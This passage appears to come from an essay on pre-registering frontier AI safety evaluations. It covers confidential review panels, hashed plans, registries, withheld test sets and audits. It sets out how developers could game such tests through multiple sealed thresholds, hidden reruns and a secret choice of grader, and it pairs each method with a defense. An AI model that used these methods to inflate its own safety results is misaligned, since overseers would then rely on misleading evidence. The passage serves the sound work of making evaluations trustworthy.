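A developer may never be able to release some attachments, such as detailed questions about biological weapons. It could give the complete plan to a regulator or another trusted body, which would compare it with the results. ISED already distinguishes between what testers should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for audits, in which company boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

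*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes how such a body might work at a large machine-learning conference. In the first year, authors would list their safety claims, the scope of each claim and how much they can disclose. In the second year, a confidential panel of five to seven academics and AISI staff would examine the restricted material. Panel members would serve three-year terms and could not judge organizations they had recent ties to.

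The panel would take at most five papers in each cycle. That limit is realistic for a few experts working carefully, but a single model report can contain dozens of tests, so a regulator would need far more staff or would have to check a random selection. Medicine's experience with registries suggests that filing plans would achieve little if nobody checked them. The regulator should also publish a list of the plans it holds and whether each result matched its plan, so that the public can see when a developer files a plan and never reports the outcome.

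### What a hash cannot prove

A matching hash proves that the released file is the one the developer hashed. It proves when the file was hashed only if an independent registry recorded the date. It doesn't show that the developer followed the plan or that the plan was good.

As with ordinary registration, a developer could file several sealed plans, say with thresholds of 1%, 2% and 3%, and open only one that the model passed. A registry can prevent this by showing how many plans each developer has filed for each model and requiring the developer to open or deposit all of them by a set date.

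The hardest problem is detecting earlier runs, because neither a hash nor a registry date can show whether the developer had already tried the plan. Carro and colleagues suggest having reviewers comment on the plan as a partial defense against registering a finished study. If the reviewers require even a small change, the existing results no longer match the approved plan. But AI tests are cheap to run, so the developer could try the revised plan before the official run.

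A stronger defense is to withhold the test items from the developer. An outside body could write or hold the prompts and release them only after the developer had filed its plan and fixed the model version. ISED considers impartial third parties suited to keeping such private test sets. The developer could still practice on similar prompts, but it could not know its score on these in advance.

An auditor with access to the company's records could look for the earlier runs in the harness logs and compute bills. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for such audits and consider the top two not yet technically or organizationally feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information the company gives them, and they could rule out significant deception only at the highest level.

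Averaging more answers per prompt also limits how much a developer can gain from hidden reruns. In the invented refusal test, which averages ten answers per prompt, publishing the best of five secret runs would lower the reported compliance rate by only about 0.15 points on average. With one answer per prompt, the reduction would be nearly 0.5 points. Extra samples do not protect against a secret choice of grader, so the entries a developer files openly and early should include the grader's name and instructions.
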